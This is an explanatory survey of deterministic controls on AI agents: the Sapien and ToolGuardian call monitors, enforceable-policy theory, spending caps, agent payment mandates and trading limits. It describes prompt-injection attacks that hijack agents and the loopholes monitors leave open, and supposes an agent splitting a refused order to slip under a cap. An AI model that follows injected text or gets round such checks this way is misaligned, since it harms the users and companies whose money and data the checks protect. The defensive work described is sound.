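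Sapien follows the agent's progress by converting the policy into a state machine like Schneider's and attaching the stored results to each state. A call sometimes fits more than one part of the policy. In one example, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both jobs begin with an inbox search. The agent's search for "Bob" could belong to either job, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. The agent then searches for "Acme" and tries to forward a message. That call is valid only if the second search belongs to the invoice job, so Sapien drops the other possibility. It refuses a call only when no remaining possibility permits it.

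### Steps that depend on outside text

Some requests depend on another document for their details, such as a request to do the tasks on an online to-do list. Sapien's first policy then allows the agent to fetch that page and leaves a gap for the remaining rules. Once the page arrives, the generator writes rules for the tasks on it, and Sapien inserts them into the gap. Progent also lets a model revise the policy as results come in, but Sapien does so only where the user has delegated the decision to a particular source.

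If a user tells an agent to follow a page, anyone who can edit that page controls part of the policy. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the policy still reflects the user's intent, because the user chose the page, and an attacker with access to it could simply add a harmful task. Users should therefore delegate only to pages that strangers cannot edit.

Other requirements concern meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. For these, a policy can include a yes-or-no question for a language model, which receives only the document and the proposed email. The answer can block an email but cannot permit one that the rest of the policy forbids. If text in the document deceives the model, the agent may send a misleading summary, but only to the recipient named in the policy.

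So Sapien is only partly deterministic. A model writes the policy and answers some of the questions in it, while ordinary code enforces the order of calls and most conditions on their arguments. That code works best with narrow tools. If the agent has a tool that runs any Python program, checking the tool's arguments would mean working out what the program does.

### Sapien's results

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with two Google models and two Anthropic models on AgentDojo's 97 short tasks and on the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark in which agents take dozens of steps across 32 applications. They compared Sapien with no policy and with an allowlist, a list of permitted tools that a model writes for each task.

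Sapien had little effect on how much work the agents completed. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer tasks than without a policy. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash attempted the full Toolathlon set, and its success rate stayed within 4% of its unrestricted rate. All four models attempted a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks and succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

Many of the failures came from wrong guesses about data the generator could not see. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury". An agent often cannot work around such an error when it affects the task's main action. On AgentDojo, Sapien refused at least one call in 20 task runs, and 11 of those runs failed.

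The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon. Its generator had to permit a tool for the whole task or not at all, so it often withheld risky tools. In an AgentDojo task based on an emailed to-do list, it withheld the email tool, so the agent could not send a reply that the list required. Sapien allowed a reply only after the agent had read the list, and only to the list's sender.

For the security test, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could make it propose any call. They assumed that a judging model would always give the answer the attacker wanted, and that a gap filled from text the attacker could influence allowed every tool. They then looked for any sequence of calls that the policy allowed and that achieved the attacker's goal. Automated checks settled many cases, partly by having a model search for such a sequence, and the researchers judged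 the rest by hand. The table gives the share of attacks each kind of policy ruled out.

| Test | Attacks per model | Allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The Sapien figures are not comparable with the AgentDojo results for Progent and FORGE. Those experiments counted how often GPT-4o carried out a fixed set of injected instructions, so the results include the model's own resistance, and most attacks failed even without a defence. The Sapien analysis assumes that an agent without a policy stops no attacks. Sapien's policies would permit 5–7% of the AgentDojo attacks, but the analysis does not measure how often a real agent would attempt them.

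Sapien's lead over the allowlist on Toolathlon is partly due to the choice of attacks. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so the researchers wrote their own and aimed them at tools and data each task already used. An allowlist is weakest against such attacks because it has to permit the tools the task needs. Sapien's generator also got a second pass to correct its draft, while the allowlist's generator did not.

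Most of the attacks that Sapien left open, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning. Usually the agent used a permitted tool in a permitted way but wrote something false or harmful. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. Code can ensure that the agent writes only to the summary file, but it cannot check whether the summary is honest. Another attack goal was only to make the agent include a certain sentence in its answer to the user, which involves no tool call. Attacks with that goal made up 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo.

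The remaining openings came from loose rules. Some policies let the agent write anywhere in a folder when the task needed only one file. Others left reading unrestricted so that the agent could explore, which also let an attacker direct it to any web page. Tighter rules would block these attacks but could also stop the agent from finding information the generator had not anticipated.

Sapien also makes agents slower. A check in code takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tasks took an average of 679 seconds with a policy and 548 without one. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

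### ToolGuardian: forbidden combinations in every task

An operator can also ban a risky combination across all tasks. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) does this with Answer Set Programming, a logic language whose rules resemble Datalog. In the paper's main example, one tool reads records from a database and another updates project entries on GitHub, a service for sharing code. Neither tool is malicious, and the task permits both calls. A simplified version of the rule that stops the combination is:

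```
risk(W) :- before(W, I, J),
           sensitive_read(I),
           external_update(J),
           not exception(W).
```

ToolGuardian blocks a workflow as risky if a sensitive read comes before an external update and no exception covers the workflow.

ToolGuardian's rule checks the order of the calls, not whether data passed between them. If the agent reads the database and then marks a GitHub task as finished, the rule blocks the update even though it contains no database records. FORGE can be more selective because its rules use records of which events influenced others. Sapien's policy can be too permissive. If the user asks the agent to post a summary of the database on GitHub, the policy will allow the update and may leave the text unchecked.

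Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and eight with several. They wrote the full rules as logic rules, as ordinary Python code and as instructions to a language model. All three versions gave the right answer every time. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations from the Python version, it still handled all 12 single-call scenarios correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight with several calls.

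The comparison shows that checks on single calls miss these combinations. The perfect scores are weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the scenarios and the rules together. The workflows were also short. In a longer one, the agent might save database records to a file, summarise the file an hour later and post the summary, and the system would have to link all three steps.

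A company can combine a standing ban with a policy for each task. Schneider shows that several monitors running on the same program together enforce all of their rules, so a call has to satisfy both the ban and the task's policy.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider mainly asked which rules a monitor can enforce. The monitors he studied observe a program's steps as they happen and halt the program before a step that would break the rule. They have no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances.

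Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation always shows in a finite history. Let Γ be the set of complete histories that obey the rule, σ a history that breaks it, and σ[..*i*] the first *i* steps of σ. The rule is a safety property if, for every such σ, some *i* exists for which

σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ for every continuation τ.

In other words, by step *i* the rule has been broken for good.

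"Never send before approval" meets this condition. If the agent sends a message at step 12 without approval, the first 12 steps already break the rule, and later approval does not undo that. The monitor can prevent the violation by refusing step 12. Basin and colleagues (2012) point out that history-based access control, which grants or denies access based on earlier actions, belongs to this class.

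The rule "Eventually refund the customer" does not meet the condition. After 30 days without a refund, the agent could still pay on day 31, so it has not yet broken the rule. The same is true on every later day, so the monitor never reaches a step that it should refuse. Sapien has this limitation too. If injected text persuades the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call for Sapien to block.

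A rule with a deadline, such as "Refund the customer within 14 days," can be broken only at a known time. This makes it a safety property, like Schneider's example of a maximum waiting time for a shared resource. But halting the agent when the deadline passes does not refund the customer, and Schneider notes that monitors cannot enforce every safety property.

According to *More Enforceable Security Policies*, a monitor that can insert actions, or suppress one action without ending the program, can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. For refunds, the company could have ordinary software pay any customer still waiting on day 13. That software would need its own payment credential and a reliable record of what the customer is owed, so it would need limits too.

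Whether an agent's message reveals confidential information depends on what the agent would have written if the information had been different. Suppose nothing in the payroll file may reach an outsider, and the agent reads the file and then emails a supplier "Thanks, all fine." If it would have written the same words whatever the file contained, the supplier learns nothing about the payroll. But if it would have written "Please call me" whenever the payroll exceeded a certain figure, the supplier could infer from "Thanks, all fine" that the payroll was no higher than that.

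A monitor records only the email that the agent actually sent. Schneider concludes that monitors therefore cannot enforce exactly this rule. They can enforce a stricter one, such as no outside email after the agent reads the payroll file, but this also blocks harmless messages. Tiffany and colleagues instead accept some leakage, conceding that a hijacked agent could reveal information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

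### Harms that depend on facts outside the record

Even a rule about a finite history works only if the record includes the facts that matter. Suppose the office manager agrees by phone to pay Hale Paper's invoice by cheque, and the agent then pays the same invoice electronically. The phone agreement isn't in the agent's history, so a deterministic check cannot refuse this payment without also refusing ordinary ones. The company has to record the missing fact, for example by requiring staff to mark an order as paid before they write a cheque.

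It is harder to record what the recipient of a message already knows. Suppose the agent may disclose a department's total payroll but not anyone's salary. It tells an outsider the total for twelve people, and a month later the total for the eleven who remain after one leaves. If no other salary has changed, the difference between the totals is the salary of the person who left. A rule could compare each new total with those the agent has already disclosed, but it would miss any total the outsider got from someone else.

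Surapani and colleagues compare this with older research on databases, where the answers to several harmless queries could together reveal a protected record. The problem is broader for agents because they combine information from many kinds of sources. An assistant with access to a calendar, locations, emails and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them shows alone.

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues rate ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements for agent authorization. Limits on aggregate effects are the only requirement for which no family scores higher than "partial". Two families score "partial": information-flow controls, which restrict which sources may influence which actions, and provenance tokens, which record how an action came about. Information-flow controls can track which sources contributed to a message, but not what the message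 reveals. None of the mechanisms limits total information use according to the original task, so violations of such a limit may be discovered only in a later audit. A suitable mechanism could exist in work that the review did not examine.

In the meantime, a company can split the two abilities between two agents. One reads payroll files but cannot contact outsiders, while the other writes to suppliers but cannot open payroll files. This prevents the direct leak as long as the agents cannot exchange messages or share files, but it rules out any task that needs both abilities. Money is easier to limit in total than information, because the amounts can be added up.

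## Spending caps

An agent spends money by paying others, as when the invoice agent sends $430 to Hale Paper, and by running up a computing bill, because the company pays for all the text the model reads and writes. A cap on either works only if software can refuse the next payment or model call.

### Caps and budget alerts

Several parties can refuse a payment before the money is spent. The company's payment service can reject the request, a digital wallet can withhold the card number, and the card issuer (the bank or company that provides the card) can decline the charge. For computing costs, a model gateway, a server that passes calls to language models, can refuse a call. Bank statements, cloud bills and cost dashboards only show money already spent.

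A budget alert also only reports spending. It sends someone a message when recorded spending passes a set amount, but the agent keeps running. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* tells customers to enforce budgets through "pre-invocation checks, not alerts after the fact".

The overspend depends on how fast the agent spends and how old the figures are. An agent that makes 20 payments an hour of $500 each spends $10,000 an hour, so if an alert relies on figures six hours old, the agent will have overspent by $60,000 when it arrives. Some controls sold as caps have the same weakness. In a post about its cost-control system TokenOps, Microsoft argues that a monthly cap on an API key cannot stop a runaway agent, because the cap acts on a total that is known only after the agent has finished. Operators need to know whether a control blocks spending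 and how quickly it updates its total.

### Limits per payment and per day

A $500 cap on each payment does little to limit spending without a cap on the total. An agent that makes 20 payments an hour for eight hours can pay out 20 × 8 × $500 = $80,000 without exceeding the cap on any payment.

The invoice policy therefore also has a daily cap of $2,000. If the running total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $2,000 at 11:58 p.m. and another $2,000 at 12:01 a.m., or $4,000 in three minutes. The time zone also matters. Daily limits on cards that companies issue through Stripe reset at midnight UTC, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*. That is 4 or 5 p.m. in California, so an agent there could use two days' allowance in one working day. Emburse, a company card provider, resets limits for US accounts at midnight Pacific time, according to its help page *Spending Restrictions*.

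A sliding window has no reset. When the agent proposes a payment of *x* at time *t*, the software adds up everything the agent has paid in the previous 24 hours and allows the payment only if

*x* + (payments in the 24 hours before *t*) ≤ $2,000.

If an agent spends $2,000 at 11:58 p.m. under a rolling 24-hour cap of $2,000, the cap does not reset at midnight, and the software refuses any further payment until 11:58 p.m. the next day. The software has to store the amount and time of each payment, because a single total does not show when each payment leaves the 24-hour window. A rolling cap can also delay legitimate work on the morning after a busy afternoon.

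The sliding window limits spending to $2,000 in any 24-hour period, but the agent could still pay out $14,000 in a week. A company that would not notice a problem for several days also needs a weekly cap.

### Payments made at the same time

Suppose the company runs five copies of the agent, called workers, in parallel. Together they have paid $1,800 in the past 24 hours when five invoices for $200 arrive. Each worker reads the running total of $1,800, calculates that another $200 is within the cap, and pays. The company has now paid $1,800 + 5 × $200 = $2,800.

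The stored total may also be wrong. If each worker writes back the result of its own addition, the record shows $2,000, and people discover the extra $800 only when they compare the record with the bank statement.

The fault is the gap between reading the total and updating it. The repair is to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, before paying:

```
lock the invoice agent's budget
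    total = payments and reservations in the last 24 hours
    if total + 200 > 2000: refuse
    otherwise: record a reservation of 200
unlock
```

While one worker holds the lock, the others wait. The first worker reserves $200, which brings the total to $2,000. The second then finds a total of $2,000 instead of $1,800, so the software refuses its payment, and the other three for the same reason. The first worker releases the lock before paying, so a slow bank does not delay the others. The software then converts the reservation to a recorded payment if the payment succeeds, or cancels it if the payment definitely fails.

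Card issuers may not keep an exact total of spending. Stripe adds up spending on a "best-effort basis", with a delay of up to 30 seconds. The delay does not affect an agent that pays once every three minutes, but five simultaneous charges could all go through even if they exceed the cap together. Stripe can also let the company's own software approve or decline each charge after the spending controls have run. A company that needs an exact cap can reserve the charge's amount against it at that point.

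Ten agents that each have a $2,000 daily cap can together spend $20,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared parent cap, such as $5,000 a day for all ten, limits the total if the system reserves each expense against both caps in the same step. The individual caps are still useful because one faulty agent could otherwise use the whole $5,000 and stop the other nine from working.

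On Stripe, a limit set on a cardholder covers all of their cards, so it can serve as a parent cap. Replacing a card does not reset its allowance, because the card's own limits carry over to the replacement.

### Retries, refunds and later charges

A running total is accurate only if it reflects what happens to each payment after the check. Suppose the payment service pays Hale Paper $430 but its reply gets lost. If the software cancels the reservation, the $430 never counts towards the cap. The software should keep the reservation and resend the request with its original identifier, so that the service can recognise the repeat and avoid paying twice. Ordinary code should derive this identifier from the order number, because a model that restarts the task might generate a new one.

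Refunds can unintentionally raise the cap. If Hale Paper refunds a $400 payment from last week and the software subtracts it from today's total, the agent can pay out $2,400 today instead of $2,000. It is safer to credit the refund to the original payment, which has left the 24-hour window, and only after the payment service confirms that the money has arrived. A company that wants to limit both its losses and the agent's activity should also cap total payments before refunds, because otherwise the agent could pay and recover the same $400 all day.

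A subscription commits the company to later payments that the agent does not request. A $50 monthly plan passes the $500 check on the first day but costs $600 over a year. The merchant starts the later charges, so they never trigger a check on the agent's tool calls. The card issuer can decline them, but this does not cancel the subscription, so the company may still owe the money. One solution is to count the full $600 at sign-up, which would put the subscription in the band that needs a person's approval. A rolling monthly limit also needs a few days' tolerance, because it would otherwise block a charge that comes slightly early.

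The amount of a card payment can also change after approval. The merchant asks the issuer to authorize an amount at purchase and collects the money later, in a step called settlement. A hotel might authorize $450 and settle at $530 after adding fees. If the $450 had brought the agent's total to exactly $2,000, the total is now $2,080, even though every check was correct when it ran. Stripe warns that later tips and fees can push spending past a limit.

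The company can reserve more than the expected amount, for example $540 for a $450 booking, and correct the figure at settlement. If the final amount still exceeds the cap, the ledger should record it in full so that the software blocks further payments until there is room under the cap again.

### Virtual cards

A virtual card is a card number that an issuer creates for limited use. It works with any merchant that accepts ordinary cards. The issuer enforces the card's limits, so they hold even if an attacker controls the agent. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that financial technology companies were introducing corporate cards for agents, with spending limits and merchant restrictions.

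Suppose an agent rents cars for a company's staff. The company could give it a Stripe card with these controls:

```json
{
  "allowed_categories": ["car_rental_agencies"],
  "spending_limits": [
    { "amount": 50000,  "interval": "per_authorization" },
    { "amount": 200000, "interval": "daily" }
  ]
}
```

The amounts are in cents, so the limits are $500 per purchase and $2,000 a day. Stripe declines a charge from any merchant outside the listed category. If the cardholder's limit is stricter than the card's, it applies instead.

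Spending limits are separate from the list of categories. A limit can apply to a single category, such as $40 a week for fast food, but it does not block purchases in other categories. It also replaces the $500 daily limit that Stripe puts on new cards that have no spending limits set. If the fast-food limit is the only one set, Stripe's remaining default allows purchases of up to $10,000 each in other categories, though the person who set it might think the card can spend only $40 a week in total.

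A merchant category describes the merchant's line of business, not the goods being bought. An agent whose card is restricted to office suppliers could still buy a gift card from one of them, and a fraudulent shop may have the same category as an honest one. Restricting a card to named merchants is more precise, but Stripe offers this only in a private preview.

A short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a substitute card number. Emburse can suspend a card automatically after one use. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI began offering in November 2026, also uses a substitute number. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent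 nor the merchant receives the real card number.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

A card issuer can enforce limits on the amount and the type of merchant, but it normally has no record of what the customer asked the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides that record. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

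AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and classes every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol tries to limit what a manipulated agent can buy by using mandates, which are signed records of what the user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the goods and a payment mandate covers the money, and each has an open and a closed form.

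| | Open: conditions for a future purchase | Closed: one final purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, which goes to the merchant | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | The merchant's final order |
| Payment mandate, which goes to the parties handling the payment | Limits on the amount, payee, payment method, date and total budget | The exact amount, payee and payment method |

When the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. Version 0.2 added payments with no human present. According to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, an agent could use this to buy tickets the moment they go on sale.

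One of AP2's sample purchases is a pair of limited-edition sneakers for at most $200 from one named shop. With no human present at the time of the purchase, it works like this:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate for the sneakers and an open payment mandate with the $200 limit. Both contain the agent's public key and expire after an hour.
2. A trusted surface, which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the user these conditions. The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check, the software signs the mandates, and the user leaves.
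3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199. The shop signs the final order.
4. The agent's software creates closed mandates for this order and signs them with the agent's key. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the order, ties both mandates to it.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, such as the user's digital wallet. The provider checks them and releases a payment token, which is a substitute card number for this purchase.
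6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks them and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order.

### Who must refuse a purchase outside the mandate

If the sneakers cost $250, the credential provider must refuse to release a payment token, because AP2 requires it to first compare the closed payment mandate with every condition in the open one. The card network must make the same comparison if it takes part. Other parties must refuse for other reasons.

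| Party | Must refuse if |
|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network where it takes part | The amount, payee, payment method or date breaks a condition in the payment mandate |
| Merchant | The items or the merchant break a condition in the checkout mandate, or the order has changed |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token is not valid for this order |

All these checks must run in deterministic code, even if a party uses a language model for its other work. A party that encounters a type of condition it does not recognise must treat that condition as failed. It can then ask for the user to return and approve the purchase directly.

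The protection depends on the conditions in the mandate. AP2 makes them optional, so an open mandate can be valid without an amount limit. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, concludes that containment comes from each deployment rather than the protocol. AP2's official sample agent for purchases without a human present sets an amount range and a list of payees, but the sample for purchases with a human present leaves these conditions empty.

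The rule against using one mandate twice is weaker than the rule on amounts. Suppose a manipulated agent signs two orders for $199 sneakers under the same open mandate and submits them at the same time. AP2 requires the agent's software to avoid this, but it allows the credential provider, the network and the processor to reject the second order without requiring them to. Since the protocol treats agents as potential attackers, a careful credential provider should always reject it. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) cites earlier studies of AP2 that examined repeated use of a mandate and simultaneous requests.

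For subscriptions, a payment mandate can set how often the agent may pay, the maximum number of payments and a total budget. The amount spent so far has to be stored between payments, and AP2 requires each payment to be added to it after it is approved. A provider that handles several requests at once still needs to check the remaining budget and reserve the payment amount in one step, as the invoice company does.

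The specification defines the limits of an amount range as whole numbers of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. This could also lead readers to confuse cents with dollars, a mistake that can raise a limit a hundredfold.

One company may also play several or all of AP2's roles. If the company that runs the shopping agent is also the credential provider, no outside party checks the amount before the token goes out.

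### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to the signing key approved this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. In AP2, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), the key can belong to the user's own credential or to a trusted company that provides the agent. If the key belongs to the company, the signature shows only that the company vouches for the user's consent. When no human is present, the agent's key signs the final order, and the user has signed only the conditions.

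If the user says the limit was $200 and the shop charged $250, the signed mandates and receipts settle the dispute. They do not show that the user read the conditions carefully, that the sneakers are genuine or that the shop will deliver them. The signatures also do not show why the agent chose that shop, and they remain valid even if injected text steered the agent to a poor product that met the user's conditions.

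Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent together. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes it as a way to turn a user's authorization into evidence that issuers, card networks and merchants can each check without relying on another company's private logs. It links the user to a cryptographic key, records the delegation and its conditions, and shows each party only the part it needs. It works with AP2 but does not require it. The evidence makes a refusal or a dispute easier to justify, but a $250 purchase still goes through if nobody checks it against the user's $200 limit.

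### JPMorgan's block on agents using card numbers

Many agents use none of this, because their users give them a card number. According to PYMNTS, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on November 13, 2026 that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, was blocking agents that shop this way. The report, which Mint reprinted as *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*, cites people familiar with the matter rather than a statement by the bank. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup where customers had allowed it.

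In October, the bank had confirmed a different block, which covers account logins rather than the card purchases in the November report. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* quotes a spokeswoman's statement that the bank does not let outside agents log in with customers' banking passwords.

A card issuer can refuse an agent's payment because card payments need its authorization. But to block only agents, the issuer has to recognise them, which executives at other large banks told the *Journal* was difficult or impossible. A limit on amounts doesn't require the issuer to recognise agents, because it applies to any charge on the card.

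Visa and Mastercard offer agent tokens that hide the card number and would give issuers more information about what the customer wants, the spending limit and whether the agent is trusted. JPMorgan has been slow to adopt them, according to the *Journal*'s sources.

Stripe's wallet, Link, has another method that also works with JPMorgan's Chase cards. It creates a one-time virtual card for exactly the purchase amount, and Stripe charges the customer's real card just after the transaction. The virtual card limits spending tightly because it has no money left for a second purchase. But merchants complain of higher fees, because the networks class it as a commercial card, and some say temporary cards make returns harder to process.

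### The cost of running the agent

Computing costs need the same kinds of cap, but the individual amounts are much smaller and there are many more of them. The cost of one task, or run, is the sum over all its model calls:

cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A call with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.06 + $0.015 = $0.075, which is within a limit of $0.15 per request. If the agent keeps looking up a supplier whose record is missing and makes 400 such calls, the run costs $30, even though every request is within the limit.

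Most gateways that can block model calls set budgets per request, key, user or team, according to Microsoft. A run may use several keys and model providers, so these gateways cannot group its calls. Microsoft describes a system, TokenOps, that gives each run an identifier and attaches it to every call, including calls by sub-agents on other machines. A wrapper around the model checks the run's total before each call, decides without using a model whether the call can proceed, and records the actual cost afterwards.

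The cost of a call isn't known in advance because it depends on the length of the answer. TokenOps therefore budgets for the longest answer allowed. If the answer in the example can have up to 4,000 tokens, the next call could cost $0.06 for the input and $0.06 for the answer, or $0.12 in total. With a run budget of $2, the agent can make 26 calls of the usual length, for $1.95. The remaining $0.05 wouldn't cover the input of a 27th call, so the software refuses it. If there is enough money for the input but not for a full-length answer, TokenOps can lower the limit on the answer's length instead.

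When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps can switch to a cheaper model, trim the prompt or tell the agent to answer from what it already has, to help the run finish within budget. Other rules detect repeated actions with the same result, oversized tool results and too many simultaneous calls. If the run reaches its cap, the software blocks every later call until an operator resumes it.

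Stopping an agent partway through a task can also lead to duplicate payments. If the invoice agent stops after paying Hale Paper but before marking the invoice as paid, the next run may try to pay again. The payment service has to check its own record to prevent the second payment.

TokenOps also had the problem of separate totals in an early test. A research agent passed its findings to a summarizing agent that ran as a separate process. The run had a budget of $2, but each agent counted its spending from zero, so together they could have spent $4. The system passed every test despite this bug. Moving the count to one shared ledger fixed the bug.

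Even with a shared ledger, simultaneous calls can overshoot the cap under the default setting. To save time, the wrapper reads a local copy of the total and updates the shared one just after the call. A stricter setting reads the shared total before every call, which adds a short network delay, and refuses the call if the read fails. A few cents of overshoot may be acceptable for model calls, but the stricter setting is worth the delay for payments to suppliers.

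Microsoft reports 27 test runs with TokenOps and compares them with no cost control. The average cost fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The sample is small, the developers ran the test themselves, and an existing gateway with a budget might have achieved part of the saving. The figures do not show whether the cheaper runs gave equally good answers.

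AWS recommends budgets at three levels. A limit on each cycle of the agent's loop catches runaway loops, a limit per task catches too much work on one request, and a daily limit catches sustained high use. AWS also recommends slowing the agent down as it nears its daily budget, so that heavy but normal use does not end in a sudden stop. It suggests enforcing the limits with Cedar policies at its gateway, though another component has to keep the running totals.

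### Purchases that nobody wanted

A cap limits how much an agent can spend, but it does not check whether the company or customer wanted what the agent bought. Microsoft acknowledges the same limitation for computing costs, since its software stops a run at a dollar amount but cannot check whether the answer is right. The software would allow a $1.95 run that produces a false report but stop one that needed another 20 cents to finish correctly.

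Some payment executives told the *Journal* that agents' purchases already lead to more returns and more fraud than people's own, including orders from fake online shops that never deliver. Almost any spending cap would allow a $90 order from such a shop. The customer may also struggle to recover the money as a fraud victim, because banks treat a charge the customer authorized differently from one made with a stolen card. Some executives said their banks plan to treat an agent with a customer's card like a relative or friend whom the customer has allowed to use it.

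Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders $180 of toner for a printer the company sold last year. The supplier is on the approved list, the price is correct and the daily total is only $600. The card issuer, the wallet and the payment service all have good reason to approve the order, because none of them has a record that the printer was sold.

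## Trade-size and other pre-trade limits

Automated trading probably has the longest public record of deterministic limits on fast software. Trading programs send orders too quickly for a person to approve each one, so brokers and exchanges run numerical checks before an order reaches the market. A US rule has required such checks since 2011. When the checks fail, regulators sometimes publish how much each check stopped.

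That record comes from conventional programs and human traders. Several US brokers only began letting AI agents trade for ordinary customers in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well the same limits work on agents.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a customer's trading agent asks a broker to buy 200 shares of Marlow Foods at no more than $50.50 each. The shares last traded at $50. The account already holds 500 of them and has an open order, one that has not yet traded, for 100 more. After setting aside money for that order, it has $11,000 in cash. The broker's software compares the new order with a series of limits:

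| Check | Limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Halt switch | No orders from a halted account | The account is active |
| Quantity | 1,000 shares | 200 shares |
| Value | $15,000 | 200 × $50.50 = $10,100 |
| Distance from the market price | At most 5% above it, or $52.50 | $50.50 |
| Duplicates | No identical order within 60 seconds | None |
| Total position | $45,000 in one company | (500 + 100 + 200) × $50 = $40,000 |
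| Credit | $11,000 available | $10,100 |

The order passes, but small changes would make it fail different checks. If the agent misplaces a decimal point and asks for 20 shares at $505, the order still comes to $10,100, and only the price check rejects it. If the agent repeats its original order two minutes later, the order passes the duplicate check, but the position would then reach $50,000, so the position and credit checks both reject it.

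A market order executes at whatever price is available, so it has no set price to check. The software has to estimate the order's value from recent trades, and should refuse the order if there is no reliable price to use.

### Shares, dollars and trading volume

A limit of 1,000 shares allows an agent to buy $5,000 of a stock that costs $5 and $500,000 of a stock that costs $500. A value limit of $5,000 allows 1,000 shares of the first stock and ten of the second. But a value limit works only if the price is correct, while a quantity limit doesn't need a price, so it makes sense to have both.

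Neither limit shows how much an order will move the market. At five cents a share, a $50,000 order is for a million shares, which may be more than normally trade in a day. Firms therefore also compare an order with the stock's average daily volume, the average number of shares traded per day. In 2022, Citigroup's London broker warned traders when an order exceeded 30% of that volume.

### Positions built from many orders

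An agent limited to $15,000 per order can still buy $900,000 of stock in an hour by ordering once a minute. People also split orders to fit under a cap. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case at Citigroup's London broker in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3,516,027 shares over from another bank, so the broker had to buy and sell that number at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit.

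Staff noticed the rejected purchase and split it in two. The first part, for 2 million shares, reached the closing auction, but the second missed it. Nobody noticed the rejected sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed up the closing price with no sale to offset it, and when the price fell back the next morning, the firm lost $2.7 million. The exchange's cap worked as written, but it did not limit the total and left the broker with half of a paired trade. An AI agent that receives a refusal as text could split an order in the same way.

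To limit the total, the software has to check the position that would result if every order traded. For purchases, the condition is

(*h* + *b* + *q*) × *p* ≤ *L*

where *h* is the number of shares held, *b* the number in open purchase orders, *q* the number in the new order, *p* the price and *L* the position limit. Without *b*, the agent could submit dozens of orders before the first one traded. As with spending caps, the software must check and reserve the amount in one step.

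The limit also needs a rule for short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares that lose money if the price rises. An account with $1 million of shares in some companies and $1 million of short sales in others has a net position of zero, but it could lose money on both. The broker therefore also needs a limit on the gross position, which is the sum of the two, or $2 million.

### Leverage and derivatives

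Leverage means trading with borrowed money. A customer who puts in $10,000 and borrows $30,000 can buy $40,000 of shares. If the shares fall 10%, the customer loses $4,000, or 40% of their own money. A cap on the customer's own cash would not distinguish this purchase from a $10,000 purchase made without borrowing, which would lose $1,000 in the same fall.

The price of a trade can be an even worse measure of its risk when the trade involves derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on another asset. A call option, for example, gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. Suppose ten options, each covering 100 shares of Marlow Foods, cost $2,000 in total and give the right to buy at $50 a share. The buyer can lose at most $2,000. A seller who does not own the shares receives $2,000 but loses 1,000 × $30 − $2,000 = $28,000 overall if the share price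 rises to $80. A spending cap would not stop this sale, because the sale brings money into the account.

The software therefore needs to measure exposure, which is how much the account could gain or lose as prices move. One common measure is delta, the change in an option's price when the share price rises by $1. If delta is 0.5, a small price change affects the ten options as much as it would affect 500 shares, which are worth $25,000. Delta changes as the share price moves, so a broker should also calculate the loss from a large move, such as the rise to $80.

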